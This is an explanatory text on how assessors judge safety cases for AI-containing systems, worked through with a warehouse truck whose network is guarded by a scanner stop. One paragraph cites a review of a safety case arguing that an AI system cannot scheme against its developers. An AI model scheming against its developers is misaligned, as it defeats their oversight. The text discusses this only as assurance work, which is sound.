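Once a design is finished, somebody has to decide whether the test results, proofs and calculations justify using it. In many industries, the developer presents this evidence in a safety case, and an assessor who didn't work on the design looks for reasons to reject the case.

### How to read a safety case

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a safety case as consisting of claims, evidence and an argument. Claims state properties of the system or its surroundings, and evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. Each step of the argument derives a claim from smaller claims or from evidence. For the truck, the top claim is that it fails to stop for at most 1 person in 100,000. A smaller claim is that the braking rule works for every possible scanner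 reading, and the evidence for it could be a proof or a test of all readings.

The assessor should check that the evidence supports the actual claim about the truck, such as "The network misses at most 1 person in 850 in this warehouse". The statement "We tested 100,000 encounters" is not enough, because it only describes the team's work. The claim about the truck also depends on the encounters being new to the network, correctly labelled and typical of the warehouse.

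Bloomfield and Rushby also want every step to be deductive, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects that this is impossible in an open world, which nobody can fully predict. They reply that the developer can state the uncertainties in the argument, then monitor them or accept them as risks. An assessor can at least question an assumption such as "nobody sits on the shelves" once it is written down, though writing it down doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

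A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why the developer included or dismissed each defeater, what assumptions that decision relied on, and how serious the consequences could be. For example, the truck's designer might dismiss the danger to people on shelves because nobody sits there. If the warehouse later starts having people count stock from the shelves, a reviewer can see from the record that the dismissal no longer holds.

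*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case arguing that an AI system is unable to scheme against its developers. It advises reviewers to decide which parts of a case are weakest before they read the developer's opinion, which could bias them. It also says that nobody can accept the remaining risk until the developer has dealt with all of the case's defeaters.

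### Questions to ask about complexity

An assessor should ask whether each part is worth including, which for a safeguard means that it prevents more accidents than it causes. Some parts are there only incidentally. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that needs a few trigonometric functions but includes a whole library of them. The developer then has to show that the unused functions do no harm.

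The assessor should also ask which parts must be trusted, meaning that the top claim fails if they fail. These parts should be few and simple, and they aren't always obvious. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and its lidar 5.2 seconds before. But the sensors' classifications kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown, and the software that combined their data kept switching which sensor it relied on. As a result, the car never correctly predicted her path. More sensors would hardly have helped, because the weak part was the software that combined their data.

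If the design has redundant parts, the assessor needs a list of everything they share. The truck's network and its scanner stop both depend on the brakes, the speed measurement, the assumed braking distance and the written requirement, and both are exposed to the dust in the aisles. One maintenance crew may also clean both sensors with the same dirty cloth.

Finally, the assessor should ask what the team must redo after a change. A good design keeps this short.

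| Change to the truck or warehouse | What the team must redo | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Tests of its misses and needless stops | Proof of the braking rule |
| New floor coating | Braking distance for both channels, and network tests if the floor looks different | Proof of the braking rule for a given braking distance |
| Lower shelves | Network tests, and the count of people outside the scanner's plane | Proof of the braking rule |
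| New scanner model | Its range, timing and undetected faults | Network tests |

### Trusting the AI component or guarding it

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two approaches to a system that contains AI. The "trustworthiness" approach relies on evidence about the AI component itself, such as careful training, tests and analysis. The "dependability" approach assumes as little as possible about that component and surrounds it with simpler parts that guard it, at least some of which engineers can verify conventionally. They favour the second approach but see a spectrum between the two, since a guard may need some AI to perceive its surroundings.

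The case for guarding is that testing alone can't show that a system meets very strict targets, and that engineers don't understand the inside of a neural network well enough to supply the missing confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are already 95 percent sure a system has no faults, then after n hours without a failure they can reasonably expect about another 10n. Without that prior confidence, the chance of running another n hours without a failure is only about even.

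A fleet can therefore start small. Suppose an aircraft type must avoid catastrophic failures for 10⁹ hours over its lifetime but will fly only 10⁵ hours in its first year. Testing for 10⁴ hours is enough for that year, and the experience gained that year helps justify flying the next. Koopman criticises this method when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is good prior confidence. He also notes that early users bear more risk. Like the other methods that count prior confidence, this one suits a conventional guard much better than a network.

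A simple guard may miss many dangers, which is the case for trusting the AI. One US study sorted 5.9 million accidents with human drivers into 37 categories, and a forward collision is only one way to crash. In American Automobile Association tests, automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against side collisions at intersections. With better perception, a car could also detect danger earlier and respond less abruptly. These are strong reasons to improve a car's AI, but they don't provide the missing evidence that it is reliable enough. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that trustworthy perception is not yet an adequate basis for assurance.

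They prefer designs with three layers, similar to a reactor's control system, limitation system and emergency shutdown. In a car, the main AI drives, a second AI with its own perception watches for danger, and a conventional backup brakes in an emergency. If the main AI takes an object for a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the second can change lanes before the backup slams on the brakes. The second AI doesn't have to be extremely reliable, because its job is to make emergency braking rare enough for people to tolerate.

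The National Academies committee's findings support parts of both approaches. It found that learned components have significant error rates, and that their validity depends on assumptions nobody can check before deployment, such as whether the training data vary in all the ways that matter. One program that distinguished bears from dogs had learned to rely on snow in the background. The committee wants developers to redesign learned components so that they keep a verified level of accuracy in all the conditions they are meant for, including rare ones. It also wants the rest of the system to allow for errors, for example by slowing down when the camera can't identify something 100 metres ahead.

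The committee treats the accuracy target as a trade-off among the cost of more data, the errors that remain, and the cost and complexity of handling those errors elsewhere. For the truck, this favours a guard, because a scanner can detect most solid obstacles and stopping is safe. The committee also notes that devices that move goods in a warehouse can have reasonably predictable surroundings. A car turning at a busy intersection has neither advantage, so its safety depends more on its AI.

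### Rules, guidance and drafts

Most of the recent official texts on learned components are drafts, proposals or guidance. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA published the proposal in November 2025 and that comments closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments. The proposal covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them, and a second proposal will adapt the requirements to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) has also released a separate draft concept paper for comment, which goes further and considers systems whose human user is remote or absent.

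The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, they had concluded in an earlier report that existing standards were inadequate for certifying safety-critical AI. In August 2025, they planned to publish the new standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Supporting reports on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, and on example uses are due in mid-2027.

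*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in a 2024 assessment of gaps in its guidance, expects physics-based models in nuclear power roles that matter for safety. It also reports a proposed rule for microreactors that anticipates autonomous operation. Neither document is binding. *GURU* describes diverse designs as the established defence against software faults that identical copies share, which is consistent with ONR's support for a hard-wired system beside a reactor's computerised one.

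Grosvenor and colleagues, whose company builds guarded AI systems, write in their abstract that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires" this pattern. They are more careful in their introduction, where they list a proposed rule, concept papers and an unfinished standard among the sources and say that the sources don't form a single certification regime. These sources show where regulators are heading, but a developer can't yet treat a guard around a learned component as a general legal requirement.

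At least one binding rule applies to road vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby report that US regulators will require automatic emergency braking on all new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. The rule does not require the braking system to be simple, and some existing systems use learned perception.

The main international standards for road vehicles bind a manufacturer only if a law, regulator or contract requires them. ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by faults. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as intended but meet a situation they can't handle, such as a network with no bugs that fails to detect a crouching person. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, uses safety cases. The National Academies committee notes that many safety standards don't directly address machine learning and that some forbid certain uses of it.

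### Four designs for the truck

The table shows the strongest claim the team could make if it tested each design for 100 days, or 100,000 encounters. An asterisk marks a value that is assumed or calculated directly from assumed rates. The three networks come from the same training process, and the truck brakes when at least two report a person.

| Design | Supportable claim: fails to stop for at most | Evidence needed | Performance cost | Likeliest way the claim is wrong |
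|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network alone | 1 person in 850 | 100 days of tests, with 100 misses* | 5 needless stops a day* | More people crouch than during the tests |
| Three voted networks | 1 in 13,000 | 100 days of tests, with 3 misses* | Three times the computing, and time to collect the votes | A new kind of clothing or reflection misleads at least two networks |
| Laser scanner alone | 1 in 1,500 | 100 days of tests, with 52 misses* | The truck waits at every pallet until somebody moves it | More people are outside the scanner's plane |
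| Network with scanner stop | 1 in 100,000, after improvements | Network tests, proof of the braking rule, and support for each line of the next table | 25 needless stops a day* | Workers switch the scanner off, or both channels share a wrong assumption |

The first three claims are limits at 95 percent confidence. With 100 misses in 100,000 encounters, for example, the true rate could be as high as 118 in 100,000. None of the three comes close to the target. The scanner alone does slightly better than the network, but it misses everyone outside its plane, assumed to be 1 person in 2,000. A truck with only the scanner would also be hardly useful, because it couldn't steer around a pallet.

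The voted networks would do much better if the truck braked when any one of them reported a person. On the earlier assumptions, all three would miss a person only about once in 5 million encounters. But this figure holds only if the networks miss crouching people independently of one another, and 100 days without a failure would support only a claimed failure rate of 1 in 33,000 encounters.

Testing the network and scanner stop together for 100 days could not support more than that either. The stronger claim depends on the argument about the scanner's design, and the assessor has to include everything that could defeat it. The next table uses 1 in 850 for the network, the figure its tests support.

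| Cause of failure, per million encounters | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail | 1.0* | 1.0* |
| Network misses someone while the scanner has an undetected hardware fault | 1.2* | 1.2* |
| Network misses someone and the scanner stop has a design fault | 11.8* | 4.7* |
| Network misses someone while the scanner is switched off | 11.8* | 1.2* |
| Network misses someone outside the scanner's plane | 10.0* | 1.0* |
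| A shared fault defeats both channels | 10.0* | 0.1* |
| Total | 45.8 | 9.2 |

The first version seemed to meet its target exactly, but that calculation included only the network's misses and the scanner's design faults. When all causes of failure are included, its failure rate is more than four times the target. In the improved version, stronger evidence lowers the estimated chance of a design fault from 1 in 100* to 1 in 250*. The scanner is off for 0.1 percent* of the time instead of 1 percent*. A second scanner is added at another height, and only 1 person in 20,000* is missed by both.

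The low figure for shared faults relies on the tests. A fault that defeated both channels every time would show up on the first day of testing. After 100,000 encounters without a failure from a shared fault, even a 3 percent* chance that one exists adds at most about 0.1 failures per million, provided the tests included the conditions that trigger it. If the floor is oily only in winter, summer tests would miss a fault that oil triggers. An assessor who insisted on using 1 in 100,000 for shared faults, the limit recommended in British nuclear practice, would get a total of 19 failures per million and reject the design.

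### Signs of a bad decision

The assessor's decision depends on assumptions that the team can check once the trucks are in use. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the safety case may no longer hold. If one car often comes within a metre of pedestrians, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case may be wrong.

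Scanner stops are a particularly useful indicator because they show when the network has missed a person, without anyone being hurt. At the assumed rate, the team should see about 30 a month. If that rate still held, fewer than 1 percent of months would have 45 or more, so the team should investigate the network if a month reaches that number.

Four other signs suggest that the design was a mistake or that the warehouse has outgrown it:

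- **Needless stops are rising.** The sensors may be dirty or the aisles more cluttered.
- **Workers bypass the scanner.** The improved design allows for only about a minute and a half a day per truck.
- **Engineers find a fault in a shared part.** A wrong braking distance, for instance, undermines the claim that such faults are very unlikely.
- **The team installs updates without new evidence.** With monthly retraining, the 30,000 encounters and 30 misses of each version support only a claim of 1 in 740, and the total rises from 9.2 to 10.2 failures per million, just above the limit.

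A single fault doesn't always mean the trucks must stop for good. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect. Aviation works this way, with prompt reports, investigations and mandatory corrections, but regulators grounded the 737 MAX when the danger was too great. The truck's team should decide beforehand which findings would require slowing the fleet down and which would require stopping it.
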